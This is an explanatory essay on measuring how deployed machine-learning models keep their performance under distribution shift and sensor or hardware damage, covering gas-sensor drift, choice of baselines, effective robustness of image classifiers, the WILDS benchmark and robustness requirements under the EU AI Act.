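# Measuring how well deployed models keep their performance under accumulated shift or damage

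## Expected performance, observed performance and the gap between them

A deployed model is a machine-learning model in everyday use. Its score usually drops as the incoming data drift away from the training data and as sensors and chips wear out. The drop alone doesn't show how well the model held up, because some conditions would have lowered any model's score. Researchers therefore compare the observed score with a baseline, the score expected under the same conditions, and most of the difficulty lies in setting that baseline.

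Electronic noses are a well-documented case. An electronic nose is an array of chemical sensors connected to a classifier, a program that identifies a gas from the sensors' readings. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) contains 13,910 measurements from 16 sensors, which a laboratory in San Diego exposed to six gases over 36 months. A classifier trained on the first two months of data and never updated identified the gas correctly in 74% of the next batch of measurements, from months 3 to 10, but in only 18% at month 16 and 34% at month 36, according to figures that *Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems* (2015) reproduces from an earlier study. Random guessing among six gases would be correct about 17% of the time.

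Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen explain in *Using context to make gas classifiers robust to sensor drift* (2020) that contact with a gas irreversibly alters a metal-oxide sensor, so an unchanged classifier can lose accuracy as its sensors change. They trained neural networks on single batches of sensor data and tested each network on every batch. Accuracy fell as the time between training and test grew.

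The worn sensors still carried the information, though. A fresh classifier trained and tested only on data from month 16 reached 99.5%, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository. That figure is probably a little too high, because measurements taken close together in time end up in both the training and test sets. Wear also doesn't account for all of the movement from 74% to 18% to 34%, because the mix of gases changed as well. Toluene is missing from months 11 to 16, while month 36 has 600 measurements of each gas.

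### Distribution shift, damage and how they build up

A classifier learns from examples, each of which pairs an input $x$ (here, 128 numbers computed from the sensor signals) with a label $y$ (the gas). Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. One can write the probability of meeting a given pair as

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x),$$

and shift can enter through either factor. If only $P(x)$ changes, the inputs look different but each still means what it meant before. A factory might start to run at higher concentrations than any in the training data, so that the readings move into unfamiliar territory while still pointing to the same gas. If $P(y \mid x)$ changes, the relation between inputs and labels has itself moved: a worn sensor may now produce for acetone the readings that it once produced for ethanol.

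How well a model can reasonably be expected to perform depends on what has changed. If only the inputs have changed, a model that had learned their relation to the output broadly enough could have kept its accuracy with no new information. If that relation has changed, a model that still applies the old one will be wrong wherever the two differ, however good it was at release. *Lifelong Self-Adaptation* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2022) classes the gas case as drift in the inputs ("incremental co-variate drift"). Wear probably changes both the inputs and the relation, and a fall in accuracy alone does not show how much each change contributed.

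Damage is a fault in the model or its equipment. A memory error may alter one of the model's weights (the numbers set during training), a chip may fail, or a sensor may wear out. Damage and distribution shift can overlap. A worn sensor is damaged equipment, but it affects the classifier by shifting the distribution of its input data, whereas an altered weight leaves the data unchanged. Stress here means any shift or damage that makes the model's task harder than it was at release. It does not always increase smoothly. Dong, Li and Yajima (2026), in *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, distinguish gradual drift, random drift, sensor failure and abrupt change, and they still count drift as a critical problem for electronic noses.

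Stress often accumulates, most obviously over time, as when each exposure slightly changes a sensor. It can also build up over the steps of a single task. Suppose a program must complete twenty steps in a row, gets each one right with probability 0.98 and cannot repair a mistake. If the errors are independent, it finishes the task correctly only 67% of the time ($0.98^{20}$), even though the steps don't get harder. Several sources of stress can also act together. For a gas sensor in the field, Warner and colleagues list temperature, humidity and background chemicals in addition to changes in the device. Their joint effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects, so testing one source at a time is an unreliable way to predict it.

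### The gap

The general form of the measure is a subtraction. For a stress $s$,

$$G(s) = A(s) - B(s),$$

where $A(s)$ is the observed score under that stress and $B(s)$ is the baseline score under the same stress. A gap of zero means that the model did as expected, and a negative gap means that it did worse. (For error rates, where lower is better, the sign flips.)

The gap is a fair measure of the model only if expected and observed performance are compared under the same stress. In a simulated sensor network from Gheibi and Weyns, software repeatedly chooses transmission settings using a model that predicts how many data packets each setting will lose. When radio interference begins, median packet loss rises by 13.33 points, from 6.23% to 19.56%. The simulation also reveals the best setting at every moment, and loss would still have risen from 5.25% to 8.84% if the software had always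 chosen it. The interference itself therefore accounts for 3.59 points of the rise, which no model could have avoided. The gap to the best possible choice grew from 0.98 points before the interference to 10.72 points during it, and only this growth of 9.74 points can fairly be blamed on the model.

In the gas data, a retrained reference (a model of the same kind trained on data from the test period) scores about 99% in the first two months and 99.5% at month 16. Nearly the whole fall in performance is therefore attributed to the old classifier, whose gap at month 16 is −81 points. Against random guessing, the gap is about +2 points. Both gaps are correct, but they measure different things, so a gap means little without a stated baseline.

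The observed score can also be misleading. In a different gas dataset, the experimenters presented the gases in separate blocks, sometimes weeks or months apart. The sensors drifted in the meantime, so their resting signal differed from gas to gas. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (2021) shows that this signal can identify trials with a particular gas before any gas is released. The drift made the test easier, so a high score would not have been evidence of robustness.

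### Why the raw numbers mislead

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) use two hypothetical models to show why accuracy under shift should be compared with a baseline. The first model drops from 80% on ordinary test data to 75% on shifted data, and the second drops from 90% to 76%. Ranking them by shifted accuracy favors the second model by one point because it started ten points ahead, even though it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5.

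Now suppose that other models starting at 80% accuracy typically fall to 70% under this shift, and that those starting at 90% typically fall to 79%. The gaps are then +5 points for the first model and −3 for the second. (Taori and colleagues estimate such expectations from a trend across many models.) Someone choosing between the two models for use under exactly this shift should still take the second, which scores 76%, but that score alone is not good evidence that the model is robust.

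Ranking by the raw drop has the opposite fault. As Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) write in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, a weak predictor "can degrade little simply because it had little to lose". For example, a classifier that guesses at random among six gases scores 17% both before and after the sensors wear out, so its drop is zero.

In one test, Navarro and colleagues took programs that forecast the paths of road users, trained them on ordinary traffic scenes, and tested them on scenes from which a large number of irrelevant road users had been deleted. They measured error as the distance between a road user's true end point and the nearest of six predicted ones. The error of a deliberately naive model, which had no information about the map or other road users, rose from 11.4 to 12.8 metres, an increase of 12%. The error of Wayformer, a much stronger model, rose from 2.4 to 2.9 metres,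 an increase of 21%. The naive model looks more robust by percentage, although its error is more than four times as large, but Wayformer looks more robust in metres, because its error rose by 0.5 and the naive model's by 1.4. The choice between percentages and metres can therefore decide the ranking, even when nobody has justified it. To address this, they score every model against two references, the naive model and the same model trained and tested without the shift.

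### Resistance and recovery

So far the score has been a single number measured at one moment. Over a longer period, the same stress can affect two models quite differently. For example, two hypothetical models both start at 90% accuracy, and the stress begins after week 0 and persists.

| Accuracy (%) | Week 0 | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 90 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
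| Rebounding model | 90 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 86 | 88 |

Each row is a performance curve, a score plotted against time. Resistance is how little performance a model loses when the stress begins. The steady model is much more resistant, losing 10 points compared with the rebounding model's 30. Recovery is how much of the lost performance returns, how fast, and what resources it takes. The rebounding model regains 28 of its 30 lost points in four weeks, while the steady model regains none.

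The rebounding model leads by 8 points in week 5, but the steady model has the higher average over the five weeks under stress, 80% to 76.8%. If both stay at their week 5 levels, the averages will be equal in week 7 and the rebounding model's will be higher from then on. Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie (2025), in *RESMETRIC*, a software tool for analysing such curves, warn that a deep, short dip and a shallow, long one can leave the same area under the curve. The average is then the same for both. For a device that must never fall below 75%, the rebounding model's first two weeks may rule it out whatever happens later.

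The baseline also affects how we judge recovery. Suppose a model that once scored 90% rebounds to 88%, and a retrained reference would also reach only 88% under the new conditions. The model has then recovered all the performance it could, and the remaining two-point drop is due to a harder task. Measured against its own past score, it would look permanently impaired.

The vocabulary comes largely from ecology. Donohue, Hillebrand and colleagues (2016), in *Navigating the complexity of ecological stability*, trace it to a 1984 review by the ecologist Stuart Pimm, who set out five components of stability that were already in common use. One of these, resistance, is the ratio of some property of the system after a disturbance to the same property before it. By that definition, the steady model scores 0.89 and the rebounding model 0.67. Pimm called the rate of return to equilibrium resilience,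 but C. S. Holling had already used that word in 1973 for a system's ability to absorb disturbance and keep its internal relationships. Both senses are still in use, so "recovery" is a clearer term for the return to equilibrium. Engineers who study self-adaptive software make a similar distinction. Koenig and colleagues compute the lowest point of a dip separately from its length and from the level the system reaches afterwards.

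Ecologists have separate terms for different aspects of stability, but they usually measure only one. Donohue and colleagues surveyed 354 ecological studies that measured stability and found that 93% of the theoretical ones and 85% of the experimental and observational ones looked at a single aspect. They warn that one measure alone can seriously understate the effects of a disturbance.

### Frozen models and systems that adapt

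Ecologists also distinguish a pulse, a short shock such as a chemical spill, from a press, a lasting change such as the loss of a species. The distinction matters when testing a frozen model, whose weights do not change after release. Such a model cannot improve under a press, so the test can measure only its resistance. Its score may recover after a pulse, but only because the stress has lifted. The interference in Gheibi and Weyns's network came in two waves with quiet periods between them, and a frozen model would presumably have scored better in the quiet periods without having learned anything.

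The same false recovery can appear in real data, where it is harder to spot. The frozen gas classifier scored 18% at month 16 and 34% at month 36, although it had not adapted. The mix of gases was different, and some contamination of a sensor's surface can slowly reverse, so part of the stress may have eased by itself. A baseline measured in both months is needed to tell whether the model improved or the test became easier.

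Recovery is a real property of a system that can adapt, but one must then decide what the system includes. *Online gas classification at the edge* (2026) reports that many embedded devices run frozen models. To recalibrate one, engineers must collect fresh labelled data from each unit, retrain the model elsewhere and load the new version onto the device. Such a system can recover only if it includes the engineers, and recovery requires their labour and some downtime. The paper's alternative is a chip that updates itself after a brief exposure to reference gases. This moves most of the work onto the device, but somebody must still supply the gases.

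Anyone comparing a frozen system with an adapting one should report what data and labels each received. On the gas data, Gheibi and Weyns report a mean accuracy of 0.35 for a classifier trained once and 0.88 for their adapting system. But the adapting system also received labels checked by a human operator, so the difference combines the effects of adaptation and the labels.

The timing of tests can also make fast recovery look like resistance. If someone had tested the rebounding model only in weeks 0 and 5, they would have measured a loss of two points, and the model would have seemed barely affected by a stress that made it wrong 40% of the time for a week.

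## Choosing the baseline

The right baseline depends on the decision it will inform. At month 16, the old gas classifier was 81 points below a retrained reference and 2 points above random guessing. An engineer deciding whether to retrain it needs the comparison with the reference, which shows how much accuracy there is to regain. The comparison with guessing shows whether the device is still of any use.

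### One model against six baselines

A hypothetical classifier scores 90% at release and 72% after its data shift. The table compares the 72% with six baselines, whose scores are also hypothetical.

| Baseline | Question | Baseline score | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own score at release | How much has it lost? | 90% | 18 points lower (80% kept) |
| Trend of similar models | Did it do better than such models usually do? | 70% | 2 points higher |
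| Retrained reference | How much would up-to-date training data gain? | 75% | 3 points lower (96% of the reference's score) |
| Naive predictor | Is it better than a trivial rule? | 40% | 32 points higher |
| Human performance | How well do people do the same task? | 88% | 16 points lower |
| Required minimum | Is it good enough for the job? | 80% | 8 points lower |

The release score is the easiest baseline to obtain because the developer already has it. For a system that runs continuously, an undisturbed copy can serve the same purpose. However, measuring against the release score counts the whole drop in performance against the model, including any part that comes from a harder task.

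Researchers find the trend by fitting a line to other models' scores before and after the shift. They then use the line to predict the shifted score of a model that scores 90% before the shift. The model scores 2 points above this prediction, and that difference is its effective robustness. Because this measure compares a model with its peers, a model can do well on it even when all the models perform badly after the shift.

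Comparing the deployed model with a reference model retrained on new data shows how much of the lost performance comes from outdated training data and how much from a harder task. Of the 18 points lost, retraining would recover only 3, so the other 15 come from the harder task. This assumes the reference had enough data to learn from. If the engineers could label only a few hundred new examples, the reference may score too low, which would make the deployed model look better than it is.

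The naive predictor in this example always gives the most common label, so its 40% is what a model can score without using the input. Subtracting that 40% changes the percentages. The model's 72% is 96% of the reference's 75%, but the model's 32 points above 40% are only 91% of the reference's 35. If the naive predictor would also have scored 40% at release, the model has kept 32 of its original 50 points above that level, or 64%, compared with 80% when all points are counted.

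The human score of 88% suggests that the shifted data still contain most of the information needed for the task, but only if the people saw the same inputs as the model, as they do in studies of distorted images.

The owner needs to consider the baselines together to decide what to do. Retraining would lift the model to about 75%, 5 points short of the required 80%. People reach 88%, so 80% is probably attainable from the same data. The owner should therefore look for a different kind of model, or give the task to people, before paying for retraining.

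### What usually happens and what should happen

"Expected performance" can mean how well a model is likely to do, as when a forecaster expects rain, or how well it ought to do, as when an employer expects punctuality. The trend is an expectation in the first sense, since it predicts a score without setting it as a standard. A normative baseline is an expectation in the second sense.

Of the six baselines, only the required minimum is an obligation in itself. The others are facts or predictions about scores, and they become obligations only when someone supplies a reason. For example, a hospital might decide that a model must never do worse than the staff it replaces, which would make the human score of 88% a minimum. Or a supplier might promise in a contract that the model will keep its release score.

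The usual decline among similar models is the weakest baseline, because a model can beat it and still make many errors. If similar models fall from 90% to 70% accuracy, a model that scores 72% has done better than usual but is still wrong 28% of the time.

The retrained reference limits how much of the drop in performance we can fairly blame on the deployed model. Users may still require better performance than the reference achieves, because a patient whose scan is misread is no better off if a retrained model would have misread it too.

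### Keeping the test data fixed

The release score also comes from different test data. *WILDS* (2020), Koh and colleagues' benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, explains why this matters. Researchers usually subtract a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. Both the data and the model's familiarity with them change, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the shift.

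In one of the datasets, a model must find the heads of wheat in photographs of fields. The training photographs come from Europe and the test photographs from North America. Heads are harder to pick out where wheat grows densely. If the North American fields are denser, even a model trained on North American photographs would be less accurate there, and the usual subtraction of North American accuracy from European accuracy would overstate the effect of the shift.

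The remedy is to keep the test data fixed and change the training data. Ideally, one would train a second model entirely on data from the test region, using as many examples as the first model had. None of the ten datasets has enough data for that, so Koh and colleagues replaced some of the original training examples with examples from the test region and tested the new model on that region alone. On wheat, the new model scored 63.3% and the original 49.6%, a gap of 13.7 points. The true gap could be somewhat larger, because the new model was trained on both regions and might have scored higher if trained only on the test region.

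They could make this comparison for only four of the ten datasets. For three others they kept the usual comparison, which is reasonable where the training and test settings are interchangeable. In a wildlife dataset, for instance, they divided the automatic cameras at random between training and testing, with over 200 for training, so there is little reason to think that the test cameras are harder. The argument is weaker for a dataset of tissue images from only five hospitals. Accuracy at detecting tumours fell from 93.2% to 70.3%, and some of that 22.9-point drop may have occurred because the test hospital's images are harder to classify. Accuracy on the shifted images also had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs.

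For two datasets, "WILDS: A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts" compares average accuracy with accuracy on the worst-served groups. A classifier of toxic comments scored 92.2% on average but 56.0% on its worst group of comments mentioning a particular demographic identity. This 36.2-point difference is the largest in the benchmark, but it measures unequal performance between groups, so it is not evidence that the shift in comments is harsher than the shift in wheat fields. For the remaining dataset, of molecules, the baseline comes from a random split of all the data.

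### The same formula with two references

Navarro and colleagues, whose tests of traffic forecasts appeared above, made the choice of reference explicit. They took about 45,000 traffic scenes and held some out in three ways: scenes with many irrelevant road users (which they then deleted), scenes with high safety relevance, and scenes on distinctive road layouts. They tested each model on scenes like those in its training data ("seen") and on the held-out scenes ("unseen"). For each error measure $m$, Navarro and colleagues divide the reference's error by the model's:

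$$\rho_{\text{seen}} = \frac{m_{\text{seen}}(\text{reference})}{m_{\text{seen}}(\text{model})}, \qquad \rho_{\text{unseen}} = \frac{m_{\text{unseen}}(\text{reference})}{m_{\text{unseen}}(\text{model})}.$$

A ratio above 1 means that the model had less error than the reference. The score for one test is the average, over five error measures, of

$$\sqrt{\rho_{\text{seen}} \cdot \rho_{\text{unseen}}}.$$

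Quality and stability use the same formula with different reference scores. Quality uses the naive model's score, while stability uses the evaluated model's own score when the scenes are split at random, with no deliberate shift.

Quality and stability can differ widely, as Wayformer's end-point error in the test with deleted road users shows. The naive model's error was 4.7 times Wayformer's on seen scenes and 4.3 times on unseen ones, which gives a quality of 4.5. Wayformer's errors under the random split were 0.95 and 0.79 times its errors in the deletion test, which gives a stability of 0.87.

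Averaging the published scores over the three tests gives these results:

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The quality and stability rankings are nearly opposite. Wayformer and AutoBot lead on quality but come last on stability. The naive model ranks first on stability despite having the lowest quality. A model could in principle lead on both, so the formula doesn't force this result.

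Stability is open to Koh and colleagues' objection because it compares errors on different scenes. The naive model's high average comes entirely from the test on distinctive road layouts, where it scored 1.19. Its end-point errors in that test were about 8 metres on both seen and unseen roads, compared with more than 10 metres under the random split, so these scenes were probably just easier for it. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per test, so small differences between the other models, such as the 0.02 between MTR and SceneTransformer, could be due to chance.

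Averaging over the five error measures also hides how models do on the one closest to safety, the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 0.25 metres of another road user's actual path. On the scenes with deleted road users, this share was 4.2% for Wayformer and 3.3% for the naive model, even though Wayformer had the best quality score. AutoBot had the lowest share, 2.6%, despite having the worst stability score.

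Navarro and colleagues call the choice of baseline an open problem. A model that assumes constant speed is easy to interpret, but it performs so poorly that little can be learned from comparisons with it. Their small learned model is a stronger baseline, but beating it is harder to interpret.

### Splitting a fall into its causes

A baseline gives the size of a gap without its cause. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split a rise in error into three parts. Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the distribution that the model meets in use. For an input $x$, let $R_P(x)$ be the model's average error if the old relation between inputs and labels holds, and $R_Q(x)$ its average error under the new one. Let $S$ be a distribution of inputs that are common in both. Then

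$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P] ={}& \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{familiar but harder inputs}} \\
&+ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} \\
&+ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{rare or new inputs}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the parts always add up to the total rise. The shared distribution $S$ is necessary because the old and new relations are comparable only for inputs that occur under both. To estimate $S$, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict whether an input came from the training data or the new data. They give the most weight to inputs that this classifier cannot confidently assign to either.

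Cai and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Trained on West Virginia, the model scored 70% there and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed 0.8 points of the drop to familiar but harder inputs, 6.3 to a changed relation between the inputs and having a job, and 1.4 to rare or new inputs. The 0.8 is about as large as its standard error, so it may be zero. The experimenters knew what had caused the drop because they had deliberately withheld each person's level of education from the model. People in Maryland are more educated on average, so people who looked identical to the model had different chances of having a job in the two states. When the experimenters added education and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, it scored 70% in Maryland.

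In another experiment, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under lost about 17 points of accuracy when tested on the general population, and nearly all of that loss came from rare or new inputs. Training a model on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented in the training data, giving older people more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data.

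How much of a fall in accuracy counts as the model's failure depends on what score was attainable. Cai and colleagues expected young people to be easier to predict, since most are still in school, so no model should have to match its accuracy on young people when tested on the general population. The model trained only on young people fell 17 points. If the attainable score is 73%, its training accounts for about 7 of them. But the reweighted model in the other experiment reached 80% on the general population, and if that is the attainable score, training accounts for 14. Splitting the fall by cause also requires an estimate of what a good model could have scored, so it does not remove the need for the retrained reference.

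It also seems wrong to blame a frozen model for a relation that changed after its release. In the Maryland case, though, the fault lies in the choice of inputs, because the model's designers could have avoided most of the loss by including education.

The split also depends on which features describe the inputs, so a finding that the relation between features and labels changed partly reflects the choice of features. Cai and colleagues compared two networks that classify land use from the same satellite images, using each network's internal features in place of the raw images. A standard network's performance fell 7.4 points, with almost all of the loss coming from changes in the features. The the other network's training had made old and new images hard to tell apart by their features. Its performance fell by a similar 7.0 points, but 1.7 came from changes in the features and 5.3 from a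 changed relation between features and labels.

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) breaks down the average change in performance in more detail than earlier methods, with confidence intervals, and doesn't require a full account of which variables cause which. The method still needs the old and new inputs to overlap, and it cannot yet work directly on images or text. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method that searches for subgroups whose performance has fallen sharply, since a small average fall can hide a large one for some people. Before the search, an expert in the field must judge the smallest subgroup and the smallest fall worth reporting.

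### What law and standards settle

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers, schools and police forces use in decisions about people. These systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). Their instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

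In the table's terms, the declared accuracy is the system's own score at release, and the appropriate level is a required minimum without a number. The invented model's provider might have declared 90%. Article 15 doesn't set out how to decide whether 72% is still consistent with that declaration, or whether either figure is appropriate. It requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

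These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU rules already cover. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, missed their August 2025 deadline, according to the Commission's *Scope and objectives*. Following the standards will be voluntary, but the Commission calls them decisive for legal certainty.

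Existing standards leave the choice of baseline largely open. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) found that the EU had adopted only one international standard on robustness, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which gives just an overview of methods for assessing neural networks. According to the paper, the standard describes robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances. Taken literally, that makes the system's own normal score the baseline and allows no loss, which no real system could satisfy. The planned ISO/IEC 24029-3 should add tests and metrics, but again only for neural networks.

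Tamponi and colleagues argue that a robustness claim is incomplete unless it states which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which changes. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, similarly require auditors' claims to identify the system, the condition it will face and an acceptance criterion, such as a minimum accuracy on images with a stated amount of noise. Success under one condition is not evidence of success under another, and a result can go out of date when the data or the model changes.

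Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for audits from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were in agreement, and the practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on components from outside suppliers. The survey shows that people in the field find the list sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow it catch more failures. Under the requirements, whoever makes the claim also sets the value of the acceptance criterion, although a provider that breaches its duties under the Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

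### Who sets the acceptable loss

For now, the provider largely decides the minimum. It knows the system best, but it also has an interest in setting a low minimum, and the people harmed by errors may have no say. Tamponi and colleagues warn that general rules without detail leave too much room for arbitrary choices.

One response is to set a separate threshold for each use. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a video filter for children with software that detects shoplifters. The filter should pass only suitable videos, even if it blocks some harmless ones. A shop might accept false alarms to catch most thieves. If both systems lose 5 points of accuracy, the loss may be trivial or serious depending on which errors increased, so a single limit on lost accuracy would suit neither. Clinical systems would need a tighter limit than either.

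Attainable accuracy also differs between tasks. In *WILDS*, a model had to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell had received. It scored 39.8% when its training data included examples from the test conditions and 29.9% when it didn't. Both scores are far above chance, which is under 0.1%. The tumour detector scored 70.3% under shift on a task where guessing gives 50%. Requiring at least 60% on both tasks would pass the tumour detector and fail the cell classifier, regardless of their practical value.

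The case for common thresholds is that they make results easier to compare and requirements easier to enforce. Owotogbe and colleagues note that evaluations are hard to compare because they differ in test conditions, metrics and acceptance criteria. An authority that inspects many systems needs to know what to check, and a provider that sets its own threshold can choose one its system already meets.

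Requiring every model, whatever its task, to keep 90% of its release score would reward developers for releasing weaker models or declaring lower scores. A model that falls from 80% to 72% would pass, while the invented model, which falls from 90% to 72%, would fail, although users get the same accuracy from both. Dividing by the retrained reference's score instead would remove that incentive, but the invented model would then pass with a ratio of 96% while its accuracy is 8 points below what the job requires.

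A common procedure is easier to defend than a common number. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared principles and terms, and separate standards for each field that identify its risks and guide the choice of tests. A general standard could also require providers to name the baseline, metric, test conditions and minimum before they run the test. Without such a rule, the invented model's provider could see the results first, then choose to advertise that the model achieves 96% of a retrained model's accuracy.

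## Comparing many models by effective robustness

Fitting a trend to other models requires only a collection of trained models and a labelled test set from the new conditions, while a retrained reference requires labelled training data from those conditions, which often doesn't exist. Taori and colleagues introduced the fitted trend as a baseline for image classifiers. Later studies found the same trend on many other datasets, but also found shifts where it is weak, absent or reversed.

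### From many scores to one line

Taori and colleagues begin with models that nobody designed to be robust. They test each one on ordinary data and on shifted data, which gives every model an in-distribution accuracy $x$ and an out-of-distribution accuracy. On a plain graph these pairs follow a slight curve, because accuracy can't go above 100% or below zero. To straighten the curve, they convert each accuracy $a$ to its logit,

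$$\operatorname{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The fraction is the odds of a correct answer, which are 4 to 1 at 80% accuracy and 9 to 1 at 90%. They then fit a straight line to the converted scores. If $\beta(x)$ is the out-of-distribution accuracy that the line predicts for a model with in-distribution accuracy $x$, then

$$\operatorname{logit}(\beta(x)) = w \cdot \operatorname{logit}(x) + b,$$

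where the fit determines the slope $w$ and the intercept $b$. Finally, they convert the prediction back to an ordinary accuracy and subtract it from the observed one to get the effective robustness:

$$\rho = \text{observed out-of-distribution accuracy} - \beta(x).$$

In an invented example with $w = 1$ and $b = -0.7$, the line subtracts 0.7 from the logit of a model's accuracy, which roughly halves the odds of a correct answer. Model A scores 80% on ordinary data and 70% on shifted data. The line predicts 66.5% on shifted data, so A's effective robustness is +3.5 points. Model B scores 90% on ordinary data and 80% on shifted data. The line predicts 81.7%, so B's effective robustness is −1.7 points, although B still scores 10 points higher than A on the shifted data.

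Real fits look similar. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) gives $w = 0.92$ and $b = -0.49$ for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested on ImageNetV2. Other researchers gathered ImageNetV2 as a second test set by repeating the original procedure. With those values, a model with 80% accuracy on the original test set should score about 69% on ImageNetV2, and a model with 90% should score about 82%. The expected loss shrinks from 11 points to 8, so a developer can reduce the raw drop by making a model more accurate, without making it any more robust than its peers.

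The logit is a practical choice. Andreassen and colleagues compared three scales on the ImageNet scores. A line through the raw accuracies had an $R^2$ of 0.984, so it explained 98.4% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy between models. The $R^2$ rose to 0.996 with the logit and 0.995 with the probit, a similar transformation based on the normal distribution.

### Why one number is not enough

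Suppose a developer starts with model B, applies a new training method meant to make it robust, and ends up with model A. Effective robustness rises from −1.7 to +3.5 points, but accuracy falls by 10 points on both test sets. Model A looks robust only because its lower accuracy on ordinary data reduced the line's prediction for the shifted test set by more than its actual accuracy there fell.

Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness. If $f'$ is the model that results from applying a method to model $f$, then

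$$\tau(f') = \text{out-of-distribution accuracy of } f' - \text{out-of-distribution accuracy of } f.$$

In the example $\tau$ is −10 points. A useful method should make both $\rho$ and $\tau$ positive. If only $\tau$ is positive, the method has helped, but only by moving the model along the line, and other ways of raising in-distribution accuracy would probably have helped as much.

Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on images altered to fool it, can raise effective robustness while lowering relative robustness. One test used short runs of nearly identical video frames and counted a model's worst prediction in each run. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on this test, but those with the common ResNet-50 architecture had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. Models without this training were still more accurate on the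 shifted frames. Both measures can also improve together. On a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one adversarially trained model gained 22.7 points in effective robustness and 5.7 points in relative robustness.

### What the early studies found

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most of the conditions were synthetic, such as added noise or blur, but seven used unmodified photographs or video frames. They fitted each line to the 78 standard models only, because including robust models would have raised the baseline used to judge them. People had checked the labels of the natural test sets, and in a separate experiment they scored about as well on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, so an ideal classifier should lose almost no accuracy.

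The $R^2$ of the fit was 1.00 (rounded) for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied scenes. For two sets of video frames, it was 0.95 and 0.83. The categories in the second video set match ImageNet's poorly, which may explain the looser fit.

Few models scored above the lines. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions were trained on much more data than ImageNet contains, and their gains were small. The most accurate of these exceptions, EfficientNet-L2, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the line. Another model, trained on 300 million images, was slightly below the line. Randomly removing images or whole categories from the training set lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

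Success on synthetic shifts did not reliably carry over to natural ones either. Among models outside the standard group, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. A developer who showed that a model resists noise and blur would therefore have learned little about how it handles a new set of photographs.

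The way a shifted test set is built can also keep the relationship between standard and shifted accuracy from being a straight line. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than that ResNet-50 scored close to chance, 0.5%. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted two lines instead of one.

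*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) widened the search to more than 3,000 trained models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours and logistic regression. The table gives some of its fits, on the probit scale.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images of ten kinds of object) | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
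| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer renderings of objects | The same objects with altered light and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

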